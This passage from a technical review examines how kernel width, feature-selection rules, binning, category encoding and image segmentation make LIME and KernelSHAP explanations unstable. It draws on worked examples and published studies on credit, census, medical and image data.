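OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically. Visani and colleagues expect a wider kernel to lower R², because a straight line fits a large piece of a smooth curve less well than a small piece. They also expect it to make the coefficients more repeatable, because it spreads the weight over more varied samples. The user sets a target R², and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it.

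OptiLIME gives each width a score. If R² is at or below the target, the score is R². If R² is above the target, the score is twice the target minus R². The score is therefore highest when R² equals the target. With a target of 0.9, for example, a width with an R² of 0.97 scores 0.83, and one with an R² of 0.85 scores 0.85. Because R² varies between runs, OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for noisy functions. It tries some random widths, then concentrates on the promising ones.

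Visani and colleagues first tested the two tendencies on a one-dimensional curve where, as expected, R² fell and stability rose as the kernel widened. They then applied OptiLIME to a model of the risk of death over 20 years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people in a US health survey. They set the target at 0.9 and showed explanations for two people, in which an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the person aged 65 but only 0.79 for the person aged 49. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

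The younger person's kernel width was also narrower, probably because the model is less linear around that person, and the narrower width made the explanation less stable. Part of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 could therefore come from the difference in neighbourhood size rather than from how the model treats age. Comparing the explanations at the same width would help separate these effects, but at least one explanation would probably miss its target.

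The search also relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. In the cubic example, it falls to zero and then climbs again. If the target R² is 0.4, widths of 0.84 and 3.46 both meet it exactly, with slopes of −1.2 and +6 respectively. Choosing the wider kernel would give a line that slopes the wrong way at zero. Gaudel and colleagues also found that R² did not always change in one direction on the wine data.

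A high target avoids that problem here, but the analyst still has to choose the target, and the choice affects the slope. A target of 0.9 gives a slope of −2.13, and a target of 0.8 gives −1.86. Visani and colleagues call 0.9 "a reasonable level" but do not derive it. OptiLIME does make the choice easier to state and defend, because a reader can understand a required R² more easily than a width.

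### Why no rule is accepted for real data

Researchers disagree on whether to start with a wide or a narrow kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that the same default "cannot be regarded as truly local". Binned data supports this objection, because at the default width of 0.75 × √d, a sample outside the explained bin in every column still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) sets the width at only 0.1 "to preserve locality", with only 200 samples per explanation. When Kopper tested LIME's R version, its default was different again, at the square root of the number of features.

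Fidelity alone is not enough to choose the kernel width. In the cubic example, R² approaches 1 as the width approaches zero, so maximising it would always favour the narrowest kernel. Kopper makes the same point about LIME in general, since a tiny neighbourhood contains little more than the explained point and many different lines fit it well. Gaudel and colleagues are more optimistic about fidelity because, in tests on black-box models whose important features they knew, the widths with the best R² also did best at finding those features. But for a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, LIME found only 52% of the important features on average, even at its best width.

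The best width can also differ from one input to the next. Gaudel and colleagues show three inputs to a deep network that classified the light curves of stars, and their best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A single default would suit at most one of them. But if each input has its own width, the explanations describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, which was the difficulty with the two patients.

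Kopper proposes taking the narrowest kernel whose coefficients are stable, which is nearly the reverse of OptiLIME's rule. Kopper tested this on a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle hires in Washington, D.C., running LIME repeatedly at a range of widths up to 20 and counting how often each feature appeared among the top three. On one day, temperature, wind speed and the weather situation stood out at widths between 0.5 and 1. On other days, no range of widths singled out locally important features. The selection was close to random at small widths, and when it became stable at larger ones, it consisted of features that mattered across the whole dataset.

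Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, simulated data in which the outcome was 1 only if two variables both exceeded −1/3. When the second variable is below that threshold, the first makes no difference. They varied LIME's kernel width from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points, and the smaller widths showed this pattern more clearly. They could tell which widths were better only because they had written the rule, and they report that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

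A credit dataset offers no such check, because the true local importance of each feature is unknown. *Regional Explanations* (2026) ran LIME on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features and found that slightly changing the width could substantially alter the coefficients. An analyst cannot tell which set of coefficients is closer to the truth. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as circular, since a sharply curved model needs a small width but LIME's users typically do not know the model's shape. Even knowing the full shape would not completely settle the choice. For x³ − 3x, for example, the right slope at zero depends on whether the question concerns a small or a large change in x.

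## Selecting the few features that are shown

LIME may not show the reader most of the coefficients in the surrogate it fits. For a table with 30 columns, the default explanation shows at most ten features, and analysts often request fewer. Ribeiro and colleagues justify the cut by arguing that nobody can take in hundreds of weights. They used one fixed limit, K, in their experiments and left other values to future work. The cut makes small errors matter more, because a slight change in a coefficient can decide whether a feature appears.

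### Three selection rules

The user sets K, the number of features to show, and can also choose a selection rule. The software picks the features, refits the surrogate on those alone, and lists them by the size of their new coefficients. The LIME documentation describes three selection rules.

The lasso path uses a regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ|βⱼ|, on the size of the coefficients. When λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, features enter one at a time, and LIME stops once K features have entered. The next feature to enter is the one most correlated with the residual, the part of the black-box output that the surrogate does not yet account for.

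Forward selection tries each feature alone and keeps the one with the highest R². It then tries each remaining feature alongside the first, and so on. Choosing five features from 30 takes 140 small regressions but no further calls to the black-box model.

The "highest weights" rule fits the surrogate once on all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and input value. When tabular data is binned, the explained input has the value 1 for every variable, so only the coefficient matters. If the raw numbers are used instead, a feature whose value is zero has a product of zero, however large its coefficient, and is left out.

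The default is forward selection for up to six features and highest weights for more than six. The R version does the same, according to its manual on CRAN. The two methods can select different features even with unlimited samples. Suppose a bank's table has ten columns, and seven facts about an applicant raise the estimated risk. Six are binned numbers that add 0.05 each, and the seventh is an occupation, shared by 2% of customers, that adds 0.12. So few samples have this occupation that it explains less of the variation in risk than any of the six bins. If the analyst requests six features, forward selection leaves the occupation out. If the analyst requests seven, the occupation is listed first because it has the largest weight.

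### How the cut magnifies noise

Suppose that, with unlimited samples, two features would have coefficients of 0.21 and 0.20, and that each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. The difference between the estimates has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or 0.028, so the weaker feature ranks higher in about 36% of runs. If the list has room for only one of the two, a pair of runs will produce lists with different final features 46% of the time. The full set of coefficients would show readers that the two features are nearly equal in both runs, but the shortened list leaves one of them out.

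Adding samples reduces the swaps slowly when the gap is this small. If 5,000 samples give a standard error of 0.02, then 20,000 would reduce the swaps from 36% of runs to 24%. Reducing them to 5% would take about 108,000 samples.

Such swaps matter because people often act on the ranking. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) give the example of a scientist with a model of genetic disease risk, who will study the top-ranked genes further and cares less about their exact scores.

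Selection can also be unstable when the coefficients have no noise. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) show this in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, which is unrelated to the *S-LIME* of Gaudel and colleagues. They applied the lasso to the formula y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with 1,000 samples per run. Ordinary least squares on all three features would recover these coefficients exactly every time, so ranking by them would always put x₂ ahead of x₃. Yet x₃ entered the lasso path before x₂ in about 20% of runs. When the lasso compares x₂ with x₃, the residual still contains much of the effect of x₁, so chance correlations with x₁ can change which of the two enters first. Forward selection removes the effect of x₁ completely before comparing them, and would swap them in only about 1.5% of runs.

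### One hundred explanations of one case

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIME on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 samples with 30 features each. The black-box model was a random forest of 500 trees with about 95% accuracy. They explained one test case 100 times, using 1,000 perturbed samples per run and lasso to choose five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed. The other two features varied between runs.

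They then used the Jaccard index to measure agreement across 20 runs for lists of one to five features. The table includes a support-vector machine trained on the same data and a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records.

| Features in list | Forest, one case | Forest, mean of 50 cases | Support-vector machine, one case | Sepsis network, mean of 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
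| 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

In the first column, the same two features always led the list, but judging by the scores, one came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. This case was less stable than most, since the average for five features over 50 cases was 0.80. Even that average is far from full agreement. If no two lists differed by more than one feature, 0.80 would mean that 60% of pairs differed. For the support-vector machine, the top feature never changed, but two lists of five typically shared only one or two features. The sepsis network was a hard test for LIME because 25 measurements over 24 hours gave 600 explanatory variables, and each run had only 1,000 samples.

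Someone using LIME's defaults would probably see more agreement on the breast cancer data. The defaults use five times as many samples and choose features by forward selection instead of the lasso.

Agreement also depends on where the list ends. Zhou and colleagues explained a known formula at a point where one feature had a slope of 18, two had slopes of about 11, and the last two had slopes of 5.2 and 5. A list of one or three features had the same members in all 20 runs. A list of two, which has to separate the pair near 11, had a different member in 3 of the runs. A list of four has to separate 5.2 from 5, and the runs split about evenly. (The Variables Stability Index, covered under the checks an auditor can run, measures this kind of agreement.)

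### Image segments that change sign

Noise can change the sign of a small coefficient as well as its rank. If the limiting value is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.02, about 31% of runs will produce a negative coefficient.

In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) found that the signs in LIME's explanations of a photograph can change from one run to the next. They ran LIME 20 times on every combination of two image classifiers and 100 photographs, 50 from each of two datasets. In one example, a classifier labelled a picture "Egyptian cat" with a probability of 0.45, and some of the superpixels that most supported the label in one run counted against it in another.

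They measured the sign changes of each superpixel with an entropy,

H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the estimated probabilities that its coefficient is positive or negative. H is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. A superpixel that is negative in one run out of ten scores 0.47. Bora and colleagues averaged H over all the superpixels, subtracted the result from 1, and multiplied by a measure of how well the rankings agreed. LIME scored much lower than SLICE, their modified version, with both classifiers and on both datasets. The combined score does not show how much of the gap came from signs and how much from ranks. It also counts superpixels with almost no effect, whose signs matter little.

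They also removed or restored superpixels in order of importance to check whether the explanations predicted the classifier's behaviour. For LIME, they estimated a 32% to 57% chance, depending on the test, that the label's probability would move the wrong way overall. They blurred the superpixels in this check, as SLICE does, but LIME had fitted its surrogate to images with superpixels blacked out. This mismatch may explain some of the failures.

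Users of LIME's standard picture could easily miss a change in a coefficient's sign. By default, the picture shows up to five superpixels with positive coefficients and none with negative ones, so a superpixel disappears if its coefficient turns negative.

### Correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case in which an outcome depends strongly on a hidden quantity and less strongly on a feature X₃. The analyst has X₃ and two near-copies of the hidden quantity, each with a little noise of its own. In large samples, one of the near-copies almost always enters the lasso path first, and each is equally likely to be the one. X₃ enters next, although it predicts the outcome less well than the other near-copy. The first near-copy already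 accounts for almost everything the other could explain, so the other has little correlation with the residual.

A list of two would then include one near-copy and X₃, and a reader might conclude that the other near-copy was irrelevant. Counting how often each feature appears over many runs can also mislead, because each run would select only one of the near-copies. With ten of them, each would appear in about a tenth of runs. In a simulation by Faletto and Bien, many weaker features appeared more often than the near-copies.

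The choice is arbitrary only in that chance differences between samples decide it. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that when predictors have a continuous distribution, the lasso has exactly one solution with probability one, so each sample gives one selection of features. That selection may still be poor because, according to *A Stable Lasso* (2025), the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones it correlates with.

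In LIME, the lasso problem depends on correlation among the perturbed samples. For tabular data, these samples have almost none because LIME draws each column separately. *Regional Explanations* criticises LIME for ignoring dependencies between features, but here ignoring them prevents the lasso problem. The problem would return if an analyst switched to a sampling method that preserved the correlations.

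Correlation between columns in the real customer data can still affect the list through the black-box model. If two columns were almost interchangeable in the training data, the model may rely on both about equally. LIME would then give them similar coefficients, which could swap places like 0.21 and 0.20.

### A theorem about retrained models

Correlated features cause a further problem when the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

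- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways. Suppose one model gives debt ratio a larger attribution than income, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable will be unfaithful to one of the models.

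Caraker and colleagues derive that training can produce such opposite models when the features have symmetrical roles in the data, the random training procedure treats them alike, and the type of model allows them to be exchanged, though they acknowledge that one step in the derivation is informal. Correlation alone does not guarantee this. If one feature has a clearly larger effect, the order can be stable even at a high correlation, but their simulations are inconsistent about how much larger it has to be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effect of 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

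The theorem is about retrained models, not repeated explanations of one model. If the bank keeps its model, the theorem does not rule out a faithful, complete and repeatable ranking, and more samples will reduce LIME's noise. Retraining may change the ranking because it changes the model, and extra samples cannot prevent that. The theorem also concerns importance averaged over a dataset, but Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs are at least as unstable on average, provided the randomness in training is roughly independent of the input.

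They measured the effect of retraining on the same breast cancer data, using 50 gradient-boosted models. When the models shared training and test data and differed only in random seed, 23% of the 435 feature pairs had unstable orders, meaning that the order reversed in more than one in ten comparisons. When each model used a new split of the data, 37% of the pairs were unstable, but part of that increase came from calculating importance on different test cases.

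### Three features, five or all of them

Suppose a surrogate has eight features whose coefficients, ignoring their signs, are 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.20, 0.12, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01. Each has an independent standard error of 0.02, and the software keeps the largest.

| Features shown | Runs that show the wrong set | Share of total coefficient size left out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 38% |
| 4 | under 0.5% | 22% |
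| 5 | 36% | 12% |
| 8 | none | 0% |

The list of three omits a fourth feature that is almost as strong as the third, and doesn't show that the choice was close. The list of five omits much less, but it presents all five features in the same way, so readers can't see how uncertain the fifth place is.

The full list has no cutoff, so every run shows the same features. Their order would still be wrong in more than half of runs, and the smallest coefficient would have the wrong sign in 31%. A full list also makes it hard to see which features matter, and with 600 variables few people would read it. Good agreement on a full list does not guarantee the same on a short one. Patel's correlation of 0.944, for example, covered all 12 columns, so it does not show how often a list of three would have changed.

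A list of four is the most stable of the shorter lists because it ends at the large gap between 0.20 and 0.12. An analyst has to see all eight coefficients to find that gap, and could then also choose a length that leaves out an unwelcome reason.

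## Bins, categories and segments

A feature can also drop out of an explanation because of how the analyst represents it. An analyst can change a column from four bins to five, merge two categories or redraw the segments of an image without changing the black-box model. These choices change the explanatory variables, which can change the attributions.

### A feature that disappears with five bins

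Suppose a black-box model has one input and returns it unchanged, so f(x) = x. The training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and we want to explain the output at x = 1.

LIME's coefficient is again the average output inside the explained bin minus the average outside it. With four bins, 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or −0.83 taken together. The coefficient is therefore

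2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33

With five bins, 1 falls in the bin from −2 to 2, where the average is 0. The other bins have averages of −8, −4, 4 and 8, which also come to 0 together, so the coefficient is

0 − 0 = 0

The model depends only on x, yet the explanation gives x no weight. The result would be the same for f(x) = 1,000x. Garreau and von Luxburg call this a cancellation phenomenon and demonstrate it on a linear model with ten columns, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. Drawing more samples would not restore them, and neither would changing the kernel width, which has no effect on the binned coefficients of a linear model.

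| Number of bins | Bin containing x = 1 | Average in that bin | Average in the others | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 3 | −3.33 to 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 0.91 to 2.73 | 1.82 | −0.18 | 2.00 |

With very thin bins the coefficient approaches 1, but unevenly, as the last two rows show. KernelSHAP's attribution is also 1, because for a linear model it equals the slope times the distance from the average. Thinner bins also make the coefficient noisier, because fewer samples fall inside the explained bin.

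LIME's built-in options of quartiles and deciles both give an even number of bins, which avoids the problem when values are spread evenly, but not always when they are skewed. For example, if f(x) = x and the training values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the default quartile bins give a coefficient of about −0.09 to an input between the median and the 75th percentile, and about 2.13 to one in the top quarter. The first coefficient is negative, even though a higher x always raises the output, because LIME's samples average 1.01 in that bin and 1.10 across the other three, where the few large values pull the average up.

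This happens because LIME records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the explained input. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that this merges all the other bins into a single "off" state, so the surrogate cannot distinguish values far below the explained bin from values far above it. LIME's R² would give some warning in the one-column example, since it is 0 with five bins and only about 0.1 with four. In a table with many columns, the other columns could keep R² high even if one disappeared from the explanation.

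Software packages also differ in whether they use bins. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the R package localModel creates new bins for each input it explains, while another R package, iml, does not bin numeric variables. Two analysts who keep their packages' defaults may therefore use different explanatory variables.

### New bins for the loan applicant

The bank's rule in the earlier example had thresholds at the edges of LIME's quartile bins. Real models' thresholds rarely fall there. The table shows how the explanation changes with the bins for the same applicant, whose estimated risk stays at 0.70. It assumes that the applicant is in the ninth decile for debt ratio and the second for time in the job, and that samples are spread evenly within each bin.

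| Bins | Debt ratio | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles for both | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Deciles for both | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Split at the median for both | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Debt ratio split at the median, time in the job in quartiles | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Deciles lower both coefficients because some samples outside the applicant's bin are also in the high-risk range. A median split lowers them because half the samples in the applicant's bin fall outside that range. In the last row, only the debt ratio has new bins, and time in the job becomes the first reason for the refusal.

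None of these coefficients is a mistake. "Debt ratio above the median" is a weaker reason than "debt ratio above 35%", and the label shows which one the analyst used. A reader who sees only "debt ratio: 0.14" cannot tell which cutoff was used. Sokol and Flach argue that bin edges should follow the places where the black-box model's predictions change, and they suggest finding these with a decision tree. Quartiles depend only on how the data are distributed, so one bin can contain people on both sides of a model's threshold.

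### Adding up the parts of a category

One-hot encoding splits a category such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, one per job. KernelSHAP can then give each column its own attribution, and analysts often add these up into a total for occupation. This total can differ from the attribution occupation would get as a single variable.

Suppose a model adds 0.12 to the risk of anyone who has high debt and works in retail or hospitality. The applicant has high debt and works in retail. The background data contain one customer, who has low debt and works in hospitality. If occupation is a single variable, its attribution is zero, because replacing hospitality with retail never changes the risk, and debt receives the full 0.12. If retail and hospitality are separate columns, working in retail receives +0.04 and not working in hospitality receives −0.02, so occupation totals 0.02 and debt receives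 0.10. The totals differ because, with separate columns, KernelSHAP also evaluates the model for a person with neither job, whose risk does not depend on debt.

*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) states that the Shapley value of a group of columns usually differs from the sum of their separate values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the common practice of adding up the separate values "generally not justified and false".

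### Age and race in census data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much such choices matter for two protected characteristics. Using 2018 survey data from Virginia, they predicted whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, from eight features, and whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance, from 16 features. Their models were XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

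In one set of experiments, a model was trained on the original data and kept fixed, and only the data given to SHAP was changed. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.99. When age was divided into 12 bins of equal width and each age was replaced with the median age in its bin, the person's attribution for age fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. Both explanations still pointed to the same predicted class.

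Hwang and colleagues also merged racial categories. On the insurance task, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another reduced the importance of race almost to zero. The attributions still added up to the model's original decision for 98% of people. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that merging diluted it. They had one-hot encoded race and added up the attributions of its columns, so part of the change may come from having fewer columns to add. They also searched for bin edges that would make age look unimportant. These edges generally hid the importance of age better than equal-width bins did, and the attributions still matched the original decision for at least 88% of people.

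In another set of experiments, they trained a new model for each representation. This produced the largest shifts, with age moving by as much as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Coarser bins generally made age less important. When they reduced race to Asian and non-Asian, its average attribution fell and it was the top feature for far fewer people, though its average attribution among those people was higher than before.

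The shifts of up to 20 places are weaker evidence about explanations than the fixed-model results. A model trained on binned ages has less information about age and may rely on it less, so a lower attribution could be correct. These experiments show that choosing the bins before training affects both the model and its explanation, but they do not separate the two effects.

### The input also changes

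Keeping the model fixed does not isolate the explanation completely either. Patel proved this for KernelSHAP. Let q be the step that replaces a person's age with a value representing its bin, and let B be the background data. Then

KernelSHAP(f∘q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The left side is KernelSHAP's explanation for the original person x when every age is binned before it reaches the model f. The right side is its explanation of the unmodified model for a person whose age is already binned, using background data with binned ages. The two are equal because each perturbed sample takes its age either from the person or from a background row, so binning that age afterwards gives the same record as binning both ages beforehand. Patel checked the identity on 12 people under two binnings and found the two sides exactly equal in every case.

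Suppose the bank puts debt ratios from 20% to 45% in one bin and sends the model the midpoint, 32.5%. The loan applicant's 41% becomes 32.5%, which is below the model's threshold of 35%. KernelSHAP would no longer give debt as a reason for refusal, and would even count it slightly in the applicant's favour if some past customers had ratios above 45%. But the estimated risk would also fall from 0.70 to 0.35, so the explanation would now be for an approval. Hwang and colleagues made their changes in the data that SHAP received, so their fixed-model results have the same limitation. For example, the model received a slightly different age for the person whose age fell to fifth place.

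The identity does not hold for LIME when its own binning is off. LIME then draws ages on the original scale and fits a line to the model's output, which changes in steps at the bin edges. Explaining the person with the changed age is a different calculation, and Patel found that the two calculations gave coefficients that differed by up to 0.016.

### Changes compared with the seed-noise floor

Patel tested both methods with the same random forest and 120 people as in the noise measurements described earlier. The forest, which predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000, had learned from exact ages, and Patel did not change it for these tests. In six test conditions, Patel divided age into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and gave the model the midpoint of the bin instead of the exact age. With three equal-width bins, for example,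 the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

KernelSHAP used 40 background rows and 1,500 feature subsets, with three runs per person and condition, and LIME had five runs. LIME's own binning had to be off because it would otherwise have binned age even in the comparison runs meant to use exact ages.

The table gives the median change in the attribution for age, divided by each method's seed-noise floor. The last column gives the number of people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose KernelSHAP attribution changed by more than it does in 95% of reruns with a new seed.

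| Bins for age | KernelSHAP change ÷ floor | LIME change ÷ floor | Predicted class changed | Large KernelSHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

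KernelSHAP exceeded its floor in all six conditions, and LIME exceeded its floor in two. Few predictions changed class, and the forest's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it ranks people by likely income, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.909. Checking that binning has not harmed a model's predictions therefore gives little assurance about its explanations. LIME's R² did not reflect the changes in its explanations either, as its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one in which LIME's attribution for age changed most.

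A change can be many times the floor and still be small. KernelSHAP's floor was 0.00036, so its change of 59 times the floor amounts to about 0.02 in predicted probability, or 5% of the total attribution. With ten equal-width bins, the change was 0.0012, which is easy to detect but too small to matter to most readers. More samples would lower the floor and raise the multiple without making the change bigger.

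LIME's lower multiples do not show that it is more robust. Its floor was about six times KernelSHAP's in raw units, so the same change would produce a smaller multiple. The two methods' units differ, but LIME was also about five times noisier as a share of total attribution. Patel offers two other reasons why LIME's attribution moved less. KernelSHAP's attributions must account for the whole prediction, so they have to change when it does, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change. LIME's straight line may also smooth over the steps between bins. Patel's data cannot separate these explanations, though the first has some support. People whose predicted probability moved more tended to have larger changes in KernelSHAP's attribution for age, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76 depending on the condition, compared with about 0.10 for LIME.

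The value used to represent each bin also affects the attributions. With five equal-width bins, using the median age instead of the midpoint raised KernelSHAP's change from 0.9% to 1.2% of the total attribution, but lowered LIME's from 0.26% to 0.05%. In a separate test, Patel trained a second forest on binned ages. The attributions then changed about twice as much as they had with the fixed forest and five bins, which is consistent with the larger shifts that Hwang and colleagues saw after retraining.

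### Why the two studies disagree about rankings

In Patel's study, the order of the features barely changed. The median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the median overlap between the top-three lists was complete. Hwang and colleagues describe larger changes, including age falling from first place to fifth and shifts of 20 places.

Much of the difference comes from what each study reports. Patel gives medians over 120 people, so up to half of them could have had a less stable ranking than the median. Hwang and colleagues emphasise one person's striking result and the largest shifts they saw. Both sets of results can be true of the same kind of model.

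The size of a rank shift also depends on how many items are ranked. Patel ranked 12 whole columns, counting occupation as one. The income data in the other study have only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the study ranked the one-hot columns separately. Many of those columns probably have small attributions, so a modest change in the attribution for age could move age past several of them. The 20-place shifts also came from retrained models, whereas Patel's main results came from a fixed model.

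Rank correlation also falls only slightly when a single feature moves. If age fell from first to fifth among 12 columns and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.93. A move of two places would give 0.979, which is Patel's lowest median. That median came from the condition with three equal-width bins, where age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP and 62% under LIME. The overlap of the top three is stronger evidence of stability, because it shows that no feature entered or left that list for at least half of the people.

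Hwang and colleagues used 12 bins for the person whose age fell to fifth, so each bin covered only about six years, yet the attribution dropped by more than half. Patel's ten equal-width bins had almost no effect on a typical person. The models may also help explain this difference. The XGBoost model's output may have changed sharply near that person's age, while Patel's forest, an average of 200 trees with at least ten people in every leaf, may have been smoother. Neither study tested this. An analyst cannot assume that either result will carry over to a new dataset, especially because Patel changed only one feature of one model.

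### Segments in photographs

Segments play the same role in images as bins do in tables. In an early study, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the effect of the number of segments, or superpixels, on LIME's explanations of four image classifiers, using 1,735 photographs. They scored the explanations by insertion, which starts from a blank image and restores the photograph's pixels in order of importance. If the explanation is good, the classifier's probability for the label rises quickly. Changing the number of superpixels made this score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did. However, they averaged the scores over all the photographs before comparing them, which removes most of the seed noise, so the ratio for a single photograph would be much smaller.

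Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the effect of segmentation with that of the explanation method. They explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three neural networks, using either a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. They scored each explanation by removing pixels from least to most important, then from most to least important, and taking the difference in the label's average probability between the two runs. With the same smoothing and one attribution per segment, replacing the grid with SLIC raised LIME's score from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points and KernelSHAP's from 14.6 to 17.5. Replacing LIME with KernelSHAP changed the score by no more than 0.4 points. The number of samples mattered more than either choice, since LIME scored 6.8 with 50 random samples and 24.1 with 400.

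The segments also affect how well LIME can hide part of a picture. By default, LIME fills a hidden segment with its average colour, which changes a small, uniform segment very little. In an example from Sokol and Flach, a classifier labelled a dog "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they filled every segment but one with its average colour, the probability fell only to 77%, compared with 9% when they used black. They also tested eight ways of colouring the hidden segments on 100 photographs, and average colour removed the least information. The gap widened as they increased the number of segments from 5 to 40. A segment may therefore get a low attribution because LIME failed to hide it, rather than because the classifier didn't use it.

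Some researchers try to make the segments match recognisable objects. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) describes a version of LIME that takes its segments from Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline objects in many kinds of image. The surrogate uses nothing from that network except the segments, so the fitting step works as it does with ordinary superpixels.

### Segments that hide a shortcut

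Scanned documents contain text, tables and white space instead of objects, so segmentation methods designed for photographs can divide them poorly. Telnoff and colleagues trained a neural network to sort scanned pages into 16 types, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They measured agreement between runs and also scored the explanations by insertion and deletion. Deletion blacks out the most important segments first, which should make the probability fall quickly if the explanation is good.

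| Segments | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around text | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Boxes around text, plus the background as one segment | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The text boxes did best on both scores. The grid beat SLIC on insertion but not on deletion, so these results only partly reverse the ranking that Pihlgren and Främling found for photographs. The scores are also hard to compare across segmentations. The first two rows use the same text boxes, but adding the background as a single segment cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. This is probably because the background can now be black for part of the test, which the network may never have seen in training. If so, the score depends on which areas the test can black out as well as on how well LIME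 ranks them.

A comparison based on a known flaw in the dataset is easier to interpret. Many of the pages carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers relied on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. They examined 60 pages, and LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them when the segments were text boxes. When the segments were SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. An analyst who saw only the top five superpixels, as is usual, would have missed the code on those 10 pages.

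Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the code with the background around it. Splitting the code can also make it look less important. Suppose hiding the whole code lowers the probability of "invoice" by 0.60, so the code gets an attribution of 0.60 when it is one segment. If the segmentation cuts the code into three pieces and the classifier needs all of them, each piece matters only when the other two are visible. That happens in a quarter of samples, so without distance weighting each piece gets 0.15. The attributions are the same if any one piece is enough, because each piece then matters only when the other two are hidden.

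Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 pages because the text boxes ranked the code highly on them, so the pages do not show how often SLIC misses a code in general. They do not report how often SLIC ranked a code highly when the text boxes did not. The text boxes were probably right on most of the 15 pages, given the earlier evidence that classifiers use these codes. Blacking out only the code on each page and seeing whether the prediction changes would test this directly.

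## Which variables the explanation may name

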